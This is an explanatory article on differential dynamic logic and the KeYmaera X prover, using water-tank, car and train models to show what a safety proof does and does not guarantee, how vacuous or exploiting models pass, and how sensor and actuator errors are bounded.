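# What a differential dynamic logic safety proof guarantees about a deployed physical system

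## What does a proved safety formula say?

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a formal language for proving that a machine under computer control stays out of dangerous states. André Platzer, a computer scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, developed it for hybrid systems, in which a program takes discrete steps while physical quantities, such as speed or water level, change continuously. In a car with automatic braking, for example, the computer reads the sensors and picks a braking force at separate instants, and the car keeps moving in between. Engineers can test only finitely many of the car's infinitely many speeds and distances, but a dL proof covers every speed and distance that occurs in the model.

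KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that checks these proofs, accepts a conclusion only if every step follows from a fixed set of rules. *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2020) describes it as the third prover in a line that started in 2007. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) recounts its use on ground robots, railway control and ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. In each case the result is a theorem about a mathematical model. Platzer points out that renaming the input file bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx and proving it makes no actual car safer. How useful the theorem is for a real machine depends on what went into the model, which is easiest to see by building a small model from scratch.

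### A water tank as a program

dL describes a hybrid system as a hybrid program, which looks like ordinary computer code except that differential equations are among its instructions. The whole notation fits in a small table.

| Notation | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | set x to the value of e, instantly |
| `x := *` | set x to any real number |
| `?Q` | carry on if Q is true, otherwise discard this run |
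| `x′ = f(x) & Q` | let x change according to the equation, for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| `α; β` | run α, then β |
| `α ∪ β` | run either α or β |
| `α*` | run α any number of times, including zero |

The condition Q is a test in `?Q`, and when attached to a differential equation it is the evolution domain, the region in which the equation may run. The model has no runs that violate either kind of condition. This is convenient, but it also means a proof may succeed just because the condition excludes unsafe runs.

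Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use a water tank as their example. A controller measures the level x from time to time and adjusts the flow into and out of the tank. The level must never exceed a maximum m. A literal model would have two valves, each open or closed:

```
(vin := 1 ∪ vin := 0); (vout := 1 ∪ vout := 0)
```

For the proof only the net flow f matters, so they replace the valves with it. Each pipe carries at most 1 litre per second, and the controller may pick any flow in that range:

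```
f := *; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ 1)
```

Assigning any value and then testing it is the usual way to write a choice within limits. It leaves open how the controller chooses, so the proof will hold for any controller whose choices pass the test. The plant, the physical part of the model, is the single equation x′ = f, meaning the level changes at the rate of the flow. The evolution domain x ≥ 0 keeps the level from being negative. The parentheses and star around the whole program let the controller and plant alternate any number of times.

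The model is not yet useful, because its differential equation may run for any length of time. The controller could open the inflow and not run again for an hour. So the model needs a clock t, which the controller resets to 0 each time it runs. The plant must stop when t reaches ε, the longest time allowed between controller runs. The clock alone does not keep the tank from overflowing. Suppose m is 1 litre and ε is 2 seconds. If the tank is already full, a flow of 1 litre per second passes the test above, and two seconds later the level is 3 litres.

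The fix is to make the permitted flow depend on the room left. The controller will get another turn within ε seconds, so an inflow of at most (m − x)/ε cannot fill more than the remaining space before then. The finished program has two parts. The controller restarts the clock and picks a flow:

```
ctrl:   t := 0; f := *; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)
```

The plant then lets the clock and the level run together, until the controller's next turn:

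```
plant:  { t′ = 1, x′ = f & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0 }
```

The whole tank is `(ctrl; plant)*`, one part after the other, any number of times.

At x = 0.5 the limit is (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 litres per second. At x = 1 it is zero, so the controller can only hold the level or drain. The plant may run for any time up to two seconds before the controller acts again, and this time may vary from one cycle to the next.

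### All runs, or some run

The safety claim about the tank is a single formula, with "tank" standing for the program just given, star included:

```
0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0  →  [tank] (0 ≤ x ≤ m)
```

The formula means that if the level starts between empty and the maximum, and the longest gap between controller runs is positive, then the level is between empty and the maximum after every run of the tank program. Most safety theorems in dL have the same form, precondition → [program repeated] safe.

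The square brackets, called the box, mean "after every run of the program". A run is one way of settling everything the program leaves open: which flow the controller picks on each turn, how long the plant follows the equation, and how many times the loop repeats. A state assigns a real number to every variable, here x, f, t, m and ε. Each run takes a start state to an end state, and one start state usually has many possible end states. The formula [α]P is true in a state if P is true in every state that α can reach from it. The diamond formula, ⟨α⟩P, is true if P is true in at least one of those states.

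For the tank, ⟨tank⟩(x = m) is true from any level between 0 and m, because the controller could pick the largest permitted flow and the plant could run for the full ε seconds. This doesn't guarantee that any controller will ever fill the tank. The diamond expresses that something can happen, and runtime monitors, covered later, are based on it.

A safety condition that holds after every run also holds at all times during a run. The plant may stop at any instant, and the loop may stop after any round, so each instant is the end of some run. The tank therefore cannot overflow halfway and recover before the end. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, define the box to include even evolutions of zero duration, as long as the evolution domain holds at the start.

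A proof shows that the formula is valid, meaning true in every state. It therefore covers every tank size m and every gap ε > 0, such as m = 1 and ε = 2. The formula is an implication, so it is trivially true in states where its precondition is false. If the tank starts overfull, the proof guarantees nothing about what happens next.

### Why the modelled tank never overflows

The loop can repeat any number of times and has infinitely many possible runs, so no one can check them one by one. The proof instead uses a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start, that every control cycle preserves, and that implies safety. By induction, this condition holds after any number of cycles.

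For the tank, the invariant is the safety condition itself, 0 ≤ x ≤ m. It therefore implies safety, and it is true at the start because the precondition contains it. The remaining step is to show that each control cycle preserves it. Suppose the level is x₀ when the controller runs, with 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ m. The controller picks a flow f between −1 and (m − x₀)/ε. After t seconds, where t is at most ε, the level is x₀ + f·t.

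If f is zero or negative, the level has not risen, so it is at most x₀, which is at most m. If f is positive, the level has risen by f·t, which is at most f·ε. The test ensures that f·ε is at most m − x₀, so the level is at most m. The level is at least 0 because the evolution domain excludes levels below 0.

With x₀ = 0.5 and the maximum permitted flow of 0.25, the level reaches exactly 1 after two seconds, leaving no slack. If the controller had run again after one second, the level would have been 0.75 and the new flow limit 0.125.

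The upper limit comes from the controller's test, together with the clock. The lower limit comes entirely from the model's description of the world. If the tank drains at 1 litre per second from a level of 0.5, the equation has to stop after half a second, when the tank is dry. This assumption is realistic for water, but the proof would also go through with an unrealistic one.

In many systems the safety condition is too weak to be its own invariant. Platzer's example is a bouncing ball, dropped from height H, that should stay between the ground and H. A ball at half height with a large upward speed satisfies this condition but soon rises above H. The proof therefore needs an invariant that relates speed to height, 2gx = 2gH − v², which expresses conservation of energy. Platzer's first version of the safety formula was false. It became valid once he added the assumptions that the ball starts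 at rest, that gravity is positive, and that the ball loses no speed when it bounces.

### What the proof itself takes on trust

KeYmaera X does not reason about water. It dismantles the formula with axioms, each of which replaces a claim about a program with claims about its pieces. The axiom for tests turns [?Q]P into Q → P, so every test in the model reappears in the proof as an assumption. The equation gives way to its solution. For the tank's control cycle, what remains is pure arithmetic over the real numbers:

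```
0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0 ∧ −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ 0 ≤ t ≤ ε ∧ x + f·t ≥ 0
  →  0 ≤ x + f·t ≤ m
```

Alfred Tarski showed that a mechanical procedure can decide any first-order formula of real arithmetic, though the running time can grow very fast as formulas get larger. KeYmaera X uses an external solver, Mathematica or Z3, for this step.

A proof requires trust in both the prover's core and the solver. Platzer puts the core at under 2,000 lines of code, and Mitsch and Platzer count about 400 proof-search routines, called tactics, outside it. A faulty tactic can waste time or fail to find a proof, but it cannot get a false theorem past the core. In *Formally verified differential dynamic logic*, Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues (2017) also proved the logic's rules sound in two general-purpose proof assistants, Isabelle/HOL and Coq. They found a subtle bug in how KeYmaera X renamed variables, which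 the developers have since fixed. Their result still assumes that they defined the meaning of hybrid programs correctly.

The solver is the weaker point. In *Verified Quadratic Virtual Substitution for Real Arithmetic*, Scharager, Cordwell and colleagues (2021) call the use of unverified solvers a weak link in an otherwise trustworthy proof. They wrote a verified procedure for part of the arithmetic, compared it with four existing tools, including Z3 and Wolfram Engine, on 378 benchmark problems, and reported 137 inconsistencies in other solvers. That number is a total for the comparison, not an error rate for either solver that KeYmaera X calls, but it is still concerning. A person can check the arithmetic by hand for formulas as simple as the tank's, as above, but nobody will do that for a large model.

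Even so, a wrong theorem is probably the lesser worry. The larger one is a correct theorem about the wrong system.

### When the theorem carries over to a machine

The proof covers every state that the tank program can reach from a permitted start, so a real tank that reaches only those states is also safe. A real system fits a model if it reaches only states that the model can reach. Mitsch and Platzer write this condition as ρ(γ) ⊆ ρ(α*), where γ is the real system, α* is the model, and ρ gives the pairs of start and end states for each.

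The inclusion is required in only one direction, so the model may contain runs that no real tank would perform. For example, the model's final test dropped the pipe's limit of 1 litre per second, so for an empty 10-litre tank with ε = 2, it permits an inflow of 5 litres per second, which the pipe cannot deliver. The proof covers these impossible runs too, which does no harm. Allowing extra runs is even useful, because a more permissive model is more likely to include whatever the real controller and pipes do. But the proof has to show that every extra behaviour is safe, and a model that allowed unlimited inflow would have no proof.

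The machine stays within the model if its controller becomes more cautious or runs more often. Suppose the controller never uses more than half the permitted inflow, (m − x)/(2ε). At a level of 0.5, it picks at most 0.125 instead of 0.25, and the level reaches at most 0.75 after two seconds. Every flow it picks would have passed the original test, so the proof already covers every state it reaches. The controller can also run more often, say every second, because the clock condition t ≤ ε sets a maximum cycle length but no minimum, so the model already includes shorter cycles.

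The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to a controller that runs less often than the model assumes. For example, suppose the controller computes its flow limit with ε = 2 but doesn't run again for three seconds. If the tank starts at 0.5 litres and fills at 0.25 litres per second, it will then hold 1.25 litres, which is 0.25 litres over the maximum.

A system that does not fit the model can still be safe. The cautious controller with a three-second gap reaches 0.875 litres, which is safe, but its clock reads 3, a value that no run of the model produces. The theorem does not establish whether a system outside the model is safe or unsafe.

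We can't prove that the real tank fits the model, because a proof needs a mathematical object on both sides of ⊆, and no one has an exact mathematical description of the physical tank with its particular valves and sensor. Mitsch and Platzer call the lack of a perfect model "an annoying fact of physics". An engineer can prove that a detailed model fits inside a simpler one, and this is often worth doing, but it leaves open whether the real tank fits the detailed model. Evidence for that has to come from measurements before deployment and from monitors that compare the tank with the model during operation.

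### Where the assumptions sit

Platzer's lecture slides, *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, consider what could be wrong with each part of the general formula A → [(ctrl; plant)*] S. The control program may differ from the code on the chip, and the plant may differ from real physics. The condition S may not be the property that matters; the tank theorem, for instance, covers only overflow. The precondition A is hard to forget, since the proof fails without it, but it can be so strict that it never allows the machine to be switched on.

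The shape is common well beyond tanks. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses it for a vehicle that follows waypoints, with one program for the control step and one for the motion. In the water tank, a reader can find assumptions in eight places:

- Precondition: somebody has to switch the system on while the level is between 0 and m.
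- Constants: the m and ε in the controller have to be the true height of this tank and a true upper limit on its delays.
- Tests: the real controller has to pick only flows that pass −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.
- Evolution domains: the plant really has to stay within x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε, because the proof takes both for granted at every instant.
- Equations: the level has to follow x′ = f exactly, although in a real tank the water level itself affects the flow.
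- Timing: the controller has to read the level, decide and move the valves in no time at all, since the program changes f in an instant while x stands still.
- Perfect sensing: the x in the controller's test is the true level, and a real controller has only a reading of it.
- Exact real numbers: the limit (m − x)/ε is a real number of unlimited precision, which a processor has to round.

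## Can a proof succeed because the model leaves out the danger?

Each of these assumptions removes runs from the model, so the proof covers fewer runs. Often that is reasonable. No controller can be safe if an obstacle may appear one centimetre in front of a moving car, so a model that allows this has no safety proof. But an assumption can also remove exactly the runs in which a bad controller would cause an accident. KeYmaera X correctly accepts the resulting proof, because the theorem is true. A proof is vacuous if it succeeds because the assumptions leave no run, or no relevant run, to check.

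A real machine leaves such a model as soon as there is danger, and from then on the theorem no longer applies to it.

### Proofs with nothing to check

In the crudest case, no state satisfies the precondition. Suppose an engineer enters a car's braking strength as b = −3, because braking is negative acceleration, while another line of the precondition requires b > 0. No value of b meets both conditions, so the safety formula is trivially true and can be proved for any controller, including one that drives into a wall at full speed. An engineer can easily check for this by putting the numbers from one real starting situation into the precondition and seeing whether it comes out true.

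A test inside the program can also make a safety proof trivial. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015), a tutorial for an earlier prover in the KeYmaera family, gives the example `?(a² < 0)`. No real number has a negative square, so no choice of acceleration passes the test. The only run left is the one in which the loop repeats zero times, so the theorem establishes only that the car is safe before it has done anything, which is already part of the precondition.

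A test should rule out a branch only when the real system could not take it either. Quesel and colleagues advise using simple ranges that obviously contain a value, such as −B ≤ a ≤ A, and giving the controller at least one branch without any test. In their car example, the controller may always brake. The water tank has no such branch, but a flow of zero passes its test at any level up to m, so the controller always has an option there. The test rejects every flow only when the tank is badly overfull (above 3 litres for m = 1 and ε = 2), because the upper limit (m − x)/ε is then below the lower limit of −1.

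Evolution domains are easier to get wrong, since they look like statements of physics. The tutorial has a cruise control that should never exceed a set speed s:

```
ctrl:   if v = s then a := 0 else a := A
plant:  { p′ = v, v′ = a & v ≤ s }
```

The property v ≤ s has a proof. It still has one if the controller is replaced by the single instruction `a := A`, which accelerates all the time. At v = s the equation cannot run for any positive length of time, because the car would leave the evolution domain. Time stops in the model, while a real car would simply go faster. The repair is to let the motion continue on both sides of the set speed:

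```
plant:  { p′ = v, v′ = a & v ≤ s } ∪ { p′ = v, v′ = a & v ≥ s }
```

With this plant, only the sensible controller can still be proved safe. The two regions must share the boundary v = s, because if one were v < s and the other v ≥ s, the program could never cross between them and time would stop again.

The tank model could have the same flaw. If someone added x ≤ m to its evolution domain, the flow limit would become unnecessary, and the theorem would hold even for a controller that picks any flow.

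The tank model's condition x ≥ 0 is a mild version of this mistake. At a level of 0.2 litres with the outflow fully open (f = −1), the equation has to stop after 0.2 seconds, although up to 2 seconds may pass before the controller runs again. The model therefore implicitly assumes that the controller runs again within 0.2 seconds. The controller then has to pick a different flow, since, as Mitsch and Platzer note, only flows of zero or more make progress in an empty tank. This is harmless for water, but if x were the gap between two cars, the same condition would rule out every collision in the model, whatever the controller did.

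A theorem can also cover many runs and still be useless. The tutorial's main example is a car that must stop at or before a stop sign at position S, with the safety condition p ≤ S. A car that never moves satisfies this condition, and so does a controller that can only brake. The box formula states only that nothing bad happens. If the car should also get somewhere, the engineer needs another formula, such as a diamond formula stating that some run brings the car up to the sign. Proving it would at least show that the safety rules do not keep the car at its starting point.

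### An obstacle that moves out of the way

In all of these cases a careful reader can spot the bad line, but an error is harder to find when every line looks sensible and the problem is how they interact. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues describe two such errors in models of an automated car in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022), and they extend the analysis in *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (2024).

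Their car has a nominal controller, which does the ordinary driving and which the proof treats as a black box, and a safety controller, which can override it. Only the safety controller is under verification. Each cycle has four parts:

```
env:    c := *; ?(c − x ≥ v²/(2b))
aux:    a := *; ?(−b ≤ a ≤ A)
ctrl:   if not (c − x ≥ v·ε + A·ε²/2) then a := −B
plant:  t := 0; { x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε }
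```

Here x is the position of the car, v its speed and c the position of an obstacle. The environment, env, places the obstacle. The nominal controller, aux, requests an acceleration between −b (ordinary braking) and A. The safety controller, ctrl, either allows the request or replaces it with emergency braking at B, which is stronger than b. The car starts at rest with the obstacle ahead, and the safety condition is x ≤ c.

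The test in env looks harmless because it drops only situations in which the obstacle appears closer than v²/(2b), the distance a car at speed v needs to stop with ordinary braking. The safety controller brakes if a full cycle at maximum acceleration would take the car past the obstacle. This check is flawed because it considers the car's position at the end of the cycle but not its speed.

KeYmaera X nevertheless proves this model safe, with x ≤ c as the loop invariant. If the safety controller lets the request through, the car covers at most v·ε + A·ε²/2 in the cycle, and the obstacle is at least that far away. If the controller brakes, the car needs less than v²/(2b) to stop, and env has just ensured that the obstacle is at least that far away. Either way, x ≤ c holds at the end of the cycle.

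In the paper's example, ε = 1, A = 2 and b = 3, and the car is at rest at x = 0 with the obstacle at c = 1. The nominal controller requests a = 1.8. The safety controller allows this because a cycle at maximum acceleration would cover 2·1²/2 = 1, exactly the distance to the obstacle. One second later the car is at x = 0.9 with a speed of 1.8. Stopping at a deceleration of 3 would take a distance of 1.8²/6 = 0.54, but only 0.1 is left. (The paper computes this step with a speed of 2, which does not change the outcome.) Braking at 3, the car would hit the obstacle at a speed of about 1.6. Stopping in time would require a deceleration of 16.2.

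The model has no collision because env runs next, and its test requires c − 0.9 ≥ 0.54, so the obstacle must be at 1.44 or beyond. Any run in which the obstacle stays at 1 fails the test and is discarded. If the obstacle is a parked lorry, the theorem holds only because the modelled lorry jumps forward by at least 0.44 whenever the car gets too close.

Selvaraj and colleagues call this an exploiting controller and the environment friendly. Their remedy, Theorem 1, adds a condition to the proof. The engineer first chooses a relation R(e, e₁), which lists the moves from e to e₁ that the environment must always be free to make. For the car, R is c ≤ c₁, meaning the obstacle may stay where it is or move away. Write J for the loop invariant, s for the state of the car and e for the obstacle's position. Theorem 1 requires two formulas to be valid:

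```
γ:   J(s, e)  →  [env; aux; ctrl; plant] J(s, e)
ρ:   J(s, e) ∧ R(e, e₁)  →  ⟨env⟩ (e = e₁)
```

The formula γ is the usual induction step: one cycle preserves the invariant. The new one is ρ. It means that from every state in the invariant, and for every move in R, the environment has some run that makes this move. Together they imply that the rest of the cycle preserves the invariant after every move in R:

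```
J(s, e₀) ∧ R(e₀, e)  →  [aux; ctrl; plant] J(s, e)
```

By ρ, the test in env does not block the move, and by γ, the rest of the cycle leads back into the invariant whatever env does. Selvaraj and colleagues checked the implication in KeYmaera X.

For the faulty car, ρ fails with the invariant x ≤ c. The state x = 0.9, v = 1.8, c = 1 satisfies the invariant, and R lets the obstacle stay at 1, but env has no run that keeps it there. The stronger invariant v² ≤ 2b(c − x), which holds when the car can still stop, makes ρ true because it is the same condition as the test in env. However, γ then fails, because in the example the invariant holds at the start (0 ≤ 6) but not a second later (3.24 ≤ 0.6 is false). With either invariant, the faulty controller has no proof that satisfies both conditions.

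How useful this is depends on R, which the engineer also chooses. The relation c ≤ c₁ covers parked cars and cars that pull away, but not a pedestrian walking towards the car, so Theorem 1 does not reveal when the proof relies on pedestrians keeping their distance. Including every possible move in R would not solve this, because obstacles could then appear directly in front of the car and ρ would fail for good controllers too.

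A simpler protection is a default case, a branch that is always open. In the car model it takes one small addition:

```
((env ∪ ?true); aux; ctrl; plant)*
```

The test `?true` always passes and changes nothing, so the obstacle may now stay put in every cycle. In the example, the obstacle may stay at 1 while the car is at 0.9. The car then overshoots (unless its emergency brakes reach 16.2), and the safety formula is false, as it should be. This applies the tutorial's advice about an untested branch to the environment instead of the controller.

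The 2024 paper shows that the default case and Theorem 1 are closely related. If γ and ρ hold for a relation R that includes staying put, an engineer can add the default case and the induction step remains valid. Conversely, if the induction step holds with the default case in the model, the controller does not depend on the obstacle moving away. For obstacles that stand still, the default case is probably enough. Theorem 1 is more general because R can contain other moves, and it also helps in complicated models where it is hard to see whether a default case is the right one.

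The same problem exists in reactive synthesis, where an algorithm builds a controller from a specification of the form A → G, meaning that the controller must meet the guarantees G if the environment satisfies the assumptions A. The algorithm treats this as a game between the controller and the environment. The controller can win by meeting G, but it can also win by steering into a state from which the environment can't satisfy A. Selvaraj and colleagues cite a 2014 review in which Bloem and others concluded that no existing method fully solved this. They compare their own theorem to a 2019 method by Majumdar and others, which requires that states in which the assumptions hold always remain reachable. The danger seems greater in synthesis, because the algorithm searches through possible controllers and the specification doesn't favor those that meet G. In dL a person writes the controller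 and introduces this flaw only by accident.

### A controller with nothing to do

The other error is an unchallenged controller, one that the assumptions protect so well that its decisions don't matter. Selvaraj and colleagues produce it by adding one requirement to the nominal controller: it never requests an acceleration that would carry the car further, in one cycle, than its current braking distance. In symbols, the test in aux gets this extra condition:

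```
(v + a·ε ≥ 0  →  v·ε + a·ε²/2 ≤ v²/(2b))  ∧  (v + a·ε < 0  →  a ≤ −b)
```

The first part applies when the car is still moving at the end of the cycle or has just stopped. The second applies when the car would stop before the cycle ends, and it requires full ordinary braking.

This could easily be a real design requirement. But env already places every obstacle at least one braking distance ahead, so the car cannot pass an obstacle within a cycle, whatever the safety controller does. In the paper, KeYmaera X again proves the model safe with the invariant x ≤ c, even though the faulty safety controller is still in place.

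It would also do so without any safety controller. Take ε = 1 and b = 3 again, and a car at speed 6. Its braking distance is 36/6 = 6, so the obstacle is at least 6 ahead. The request a = 0 passes the new test, since coasting for one second covers exactly 6. If the obstacle is exactly 6 ahead and there is no safety controller, the car reaches it still moving at speed 6. The condition x ≤ c still holds because the two positions are equal. In the next cycle, env has to move the obstacle another 6 ahead.

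Even more oddly, the requirement prevents the nominal controller from requesting any positive acceleration when the car is at rest, because the car's braking distance is then zero. The precondition says that the car starts at rest, so the car in this model never moves.

A common safeguard against vacuous proofs is to show that at least one safe run exists:

```
start → ⟨env; aux; ctrl; plant⟩ safe
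```

This check detects contradictions such as `?(a² < 0)`, which prevent any run from completing the cycle. It does not detect a model in which the safety controller never has to prevent anything. Such a model still has many safe runs, including those where the car stays parked, so the formula is valid.

A better check is to delete the controller and try the proof again. If the induction step still holds,

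```
χ:   J  →  [env; aux; plant] J
```

then the proof never depended on the controller. The controller is challenged if χ is false somewhere, that is, if some state in the invariant has a run of `env; aux; plant` that ends outside it. The tutorial's swap of the cruise control for one that always accelerates follows the same idea. The water tank passes, since without the limit (m − x)/ε a full tank can overflow.

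Selvaraj and colleagues warn that refuting χ directly can be awkward in a large model, because the environment, the nominal controller and the physics all interact in one formula. Theorem 2 splits the question in two. It uses a version of the invariant that also depends on the acceleration. Roughly, J(s, e, a) means that if the car held the acceleration a for a full cycle, it could still stop in time afterwards. With a₁ standing for full ordinary braking, J(s, e, a₁) is just the condition v² ≤ 2b(c − x) from before. The theorem's condition is

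```
ψ:   for some s, e, a₁:   J(s, e, a₁) ∧ ⟨env; aux⟩ ( ¬J(s, e, a) ∧ ⟨plant⟩ ¬J(s, e, a₁) )
```

In words, there is a state in which the car can still stop, but from which the environment and the nominal controller can produce a request that would make stopping impossible. If the car follows that request, it can actually end up unable to stop. If ψ is valid, some runs challenge the safety controller. A failed attempt to prove ψ helps locate the assumption at fault.

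"Some runs" is a weak requirement, though, because one dangerous state is enough for ψ. A model that includes danger at one speed and leaves it out at all others would pass. Theorem 2 rules out a controller that does nothing, but it does not show that the model contains every situation in which the controller is needed.

### Three cars and a train

The corrected car, Model 6 in the 2024 paper, has the same environment and nominal controller as the exploiting one. Only the safety controller's question changes. It now lets a request through if

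```
c − x ≥ v·ε + A·ε²/2 + (v + A·ε)²/(2b)
```

The added term is the braking distance from the highest speed the car could reach by the end of the cycle. In the earlier example, the right side is 1 + 4/6, or about 1.67, while the obstacle is only 1 away. So the safety controller overrides the request, and the car stays where it is.

The paper runs all three models through the prover with different invariants and added conditions. Model 3 is the exploiting controller and Model 5 the unchallenged one. (The 2022 paper numbers the three models 3, 4 and 5.)

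| Model | Loop invariant | Added condition | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, exploiting | x ≤ c | none | yes | obstacle has to move |
| 3, exploiting | x ≤ c | ρ | no | invariant too weak |
| 3, exploiting | v² ≤ 2b(c − x) | ρ | no | controller breaks the invariant |
| 5, unchallenged | x ≤ c | none | yes | assumptions do all the work |
| 5, unchallenged | x ≤ c | not χ | no | invariant holds without the controller |
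| 6, corrected | x ≤ c | none | yes | controller is correct |
| 6, corrected | x ≤ c | ρ and not χ | no | invariant too weak |
| 6, corrected | v² ≤ 2b(c − x) | ρ and not χ | yes | passes both checks |

The three rows without an added condition all read "yes", so someone who has only the ordinary proof cannot tell the good controller from the two bad ones. The weak invariant x ≤ c is also the natural first attempt because it is the safety condition itself, and once it works, the prover gives the engineer no reason to look further.

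Control engineering can help find the stronger invariant. A control invariant set is a set of states in which a system can remain forever, given the right control inputs. Selvaraj and colleagues show that the largest such set for this car is v² ≤ 2b(c − x). Control theorists have derived formulas for these sets for some simple kinds of motion, so an engineer could sometimes look up a good invariant instead of guessing. The controller still needs its own proof, because the set describes what is possible with the available brakes, and a particular controller may not brake in time.

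The researchers built the car models themselves as demonstrations, but they also tried the theorems on a model that Platzer and Quesel had verified in 2009. It describes the European Train Control System, a standard for running trains safely at high throughput. In the model, a controller beside the track sends each train a movement authority by radio, which consists of a position e and a speed limit d that applies beyond e. An onboard protection unit brakes the train when it gets too close to e. The radio controller corresponds to env, speed supervision to aux, and the protection unit to ctrl.

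This model also restricts its environment. The radio controller may replace an authority (e₀, d₀) only with one that satisfies d₀² − d² ≤ 2b(e − e₀), which ensures that a train able to obey the old authority can still brake in time for the new one. A bad protection unit might exploit a favorable assumption like this. KeYmaera X proved both ρ and ψ with the relation e ≤ e₁, meaning that the authority may always end at the same place or further on, so the train model passed both checks.

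Selvaraj and colleagues call this result unsurprising. Platzer and Quesel built their invariant from the condition that the train can always still be brought under control, and the stronger invariant for the car expresses the same condition. The train check shows that the theorems work on a model their inventors did not write, but it is very little evidence about how many other published models would pass.

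### Would a runtime monitor catch it?

A runtime monitor compares the running system with the model and triggers a fail-safe action when they disagree. Selvaraj and colleagues argue that it would not protect either faulty car, though it seems the natural defence against a model that leaves something out.

With the exploiting controller, the monitor acts too late. The error is accelerating at 1.8 from rest, but the verified model allows this and the proof covers it, so the monitor raises no alarm. The mismatch appears one second later, when the model requires the obstacle to be at 1.44 or beyond and the sensors still show it at 1. The monitor then triggers the brakes, but stopping takes a distance of 0.54 and only 0.1 is left.

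With the unchallenged controller, the fallback might brake unnecessarily. A monitor that enforces the model also enforces the extra requirement on the nominal controller, and harmless driving can violate that requirement. For example, the requirement forbids any positive acceleration at speed zero, so the monitor would stop the car every time it began to pull out, even with the nearest obstacle a kilometre away.

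## What happens when the real forces, sensors and actuators differ from the equations?

A model can include every danger and still describe a machine that nobody could build. The valves, sensors and brakes in the tank and car models are more precise than any real ones, so strictly speaking no real machine fits a model of this kind.

Engineers can account for these differences in the proof by choosing pessimistic values for the constants. They can also add the error to the model, with a bound on its size, and prove that the system is safe for every error within the bound.

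### Constants chosen for the worst case

The first way is cheap because dL proofs usually leave constants as symbols. Platzer, in *ETCS Verification*, a set of lecture slides on the European Train Control System, reduces braking to one formula. Here p is the train's position, v its speed and e the end of its movement authority:

```
v² ≤ 2b(e − p)  →  [a := *; ?(a ≤ −b); { p′ = v, v′ = a }] (p ≤ e)
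```

The precondition requires the remaining distance to be at least v²/(2b), and the theorem holds for every braking strength b > 0. From 20 m/s, a vehicle with b = 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, and one with b = 3 m/s² needs 66.7 metres. The theorem is true for both values, but it doesn't determine which is right for a particular vehicle on a particular day. If an engineer enters 5 and the wet road only allows 3, a vehicle that starts braking 40 metres before an obstacle hits it at about 12.6 m/s.

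The value of b in the device has to be a true lower bound on the real braking. The test `?(a ≤ −b)` suits this because it lets the vehicle brake at any strength from b upwards. Many other models use the assignment `a := −b` instead. A car that brakes harder than b then no longer matches the model. This is hardly dangerous, but the theorem, read strictly, no longer covers the car.

Whether the safe bound is a minimum or a maximum depends on the constant. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses a minimum for the robot's braking but a maximum for its acceleration, its reaction delay and the speed of obstacles.

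They also point out that an engineer can enter the braking strength b that the current terrain allows, or a lower obstacle speed when only slow obstacles are around. But b is constant throughout a run of the model, so changing it during a drive needs care. Take a car travelling at 20 m/s, 45 metres from an obstacle, on a dry road with b = 5 m/s². It can stop in 40 metres. If the road becomes wet and b drops to 3, the car needs 66.7 metres, and the theorem for b = 3 does not apply at that speed and distance. Raising b during a drive is safe, because a car that could stop with weaker brakes can also stop with stronger ones, but lowering it is safe only if the car already has the extra room.

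### A tank with a bad sensor, a bad valve and a slow clock

Some errors don't fit into a constant that the model already has. The tank model, for instance, has no constant for the difference between the true level and the reading. Mitsch and Platzer therefore extend it with three bounds: the reading xs is within u of the true level x, the real inflow is at most d times the chosen flow, and the controller's clock runs slow by at most a fraction c. In the notation used so far, one cycle becomes:

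```
sense:  xs := *; ?(x − u ≤ xs ≤ x + u)
ctrl:   t := 0; f := *; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − xs − u)·(1 − c)/(d·ε))
plant:  { t′ ≥ 1 − c, x′ ≤ f·d & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0 }
```

The controller's test now uses xs, while the water still moves according to x. The new flow limit follows from three worst cases:

- The true level may be as high as xs + u, so the controller can only count on m − xs − u litres of free space.
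- The clock may need up to ε/(1 − c) real seconds to show ε, so the next controller run may come that late.
- During this time the level may rise by f·d litres per second.

The total rise is therefore at most f·d·ε/(1 − c). The limit in the test comes from requiring this rise to be at most m − xs − u and solving for f. With u = 0, d = 1 and c = 0, this limit equals the old one, (m − x)/ε.

Suppose m = 1 and ε = 2 as before, the sensor reads 0.5, and the illustrative bounds are u = 0.05, d = 1.1 and c = 0.02. The flow limit is then 0.45 · 0.98/2.2, or about 0.20 litres per second, compared with 0.25 in the ideal model. If the controller keeps using 0.25 and all three errors are at their worst, the true level is 0.55 litres, the real inflow is 0.275 litres per second, and the valve stays open for 2.04 seconds. The level reaches 1.11 litres and the tank overflows, whereas with the lower flow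 the level reaches exactly 1 litre.

As a tradeoff, the tank fills more slowly and some of its capacity goes unused. The controller may hold the level steady (f = 0) only while the reading is at most 0.95. If the sensor reads 0.05 too high, the true level at that limit is only 0.90, so a tenth of the tank stays empty.

This model describes the plant with differential inequalities instead of equations. An equation such as x′ = f fixes the rate of change, so from a given start the level can follow only one curve. The inequality x′ ≤ f·d only limits how fast the level can rise. The level may rise quickly, then slowly, then fall, and the proof has to cover every such curve. Since there is no single solution to substitute, the proof compares rates. If one quantity starts no higher than another and never grows faster, it stays no higher. Here the level never rises above a straight line that starts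 at the current level and climbs at f·d.

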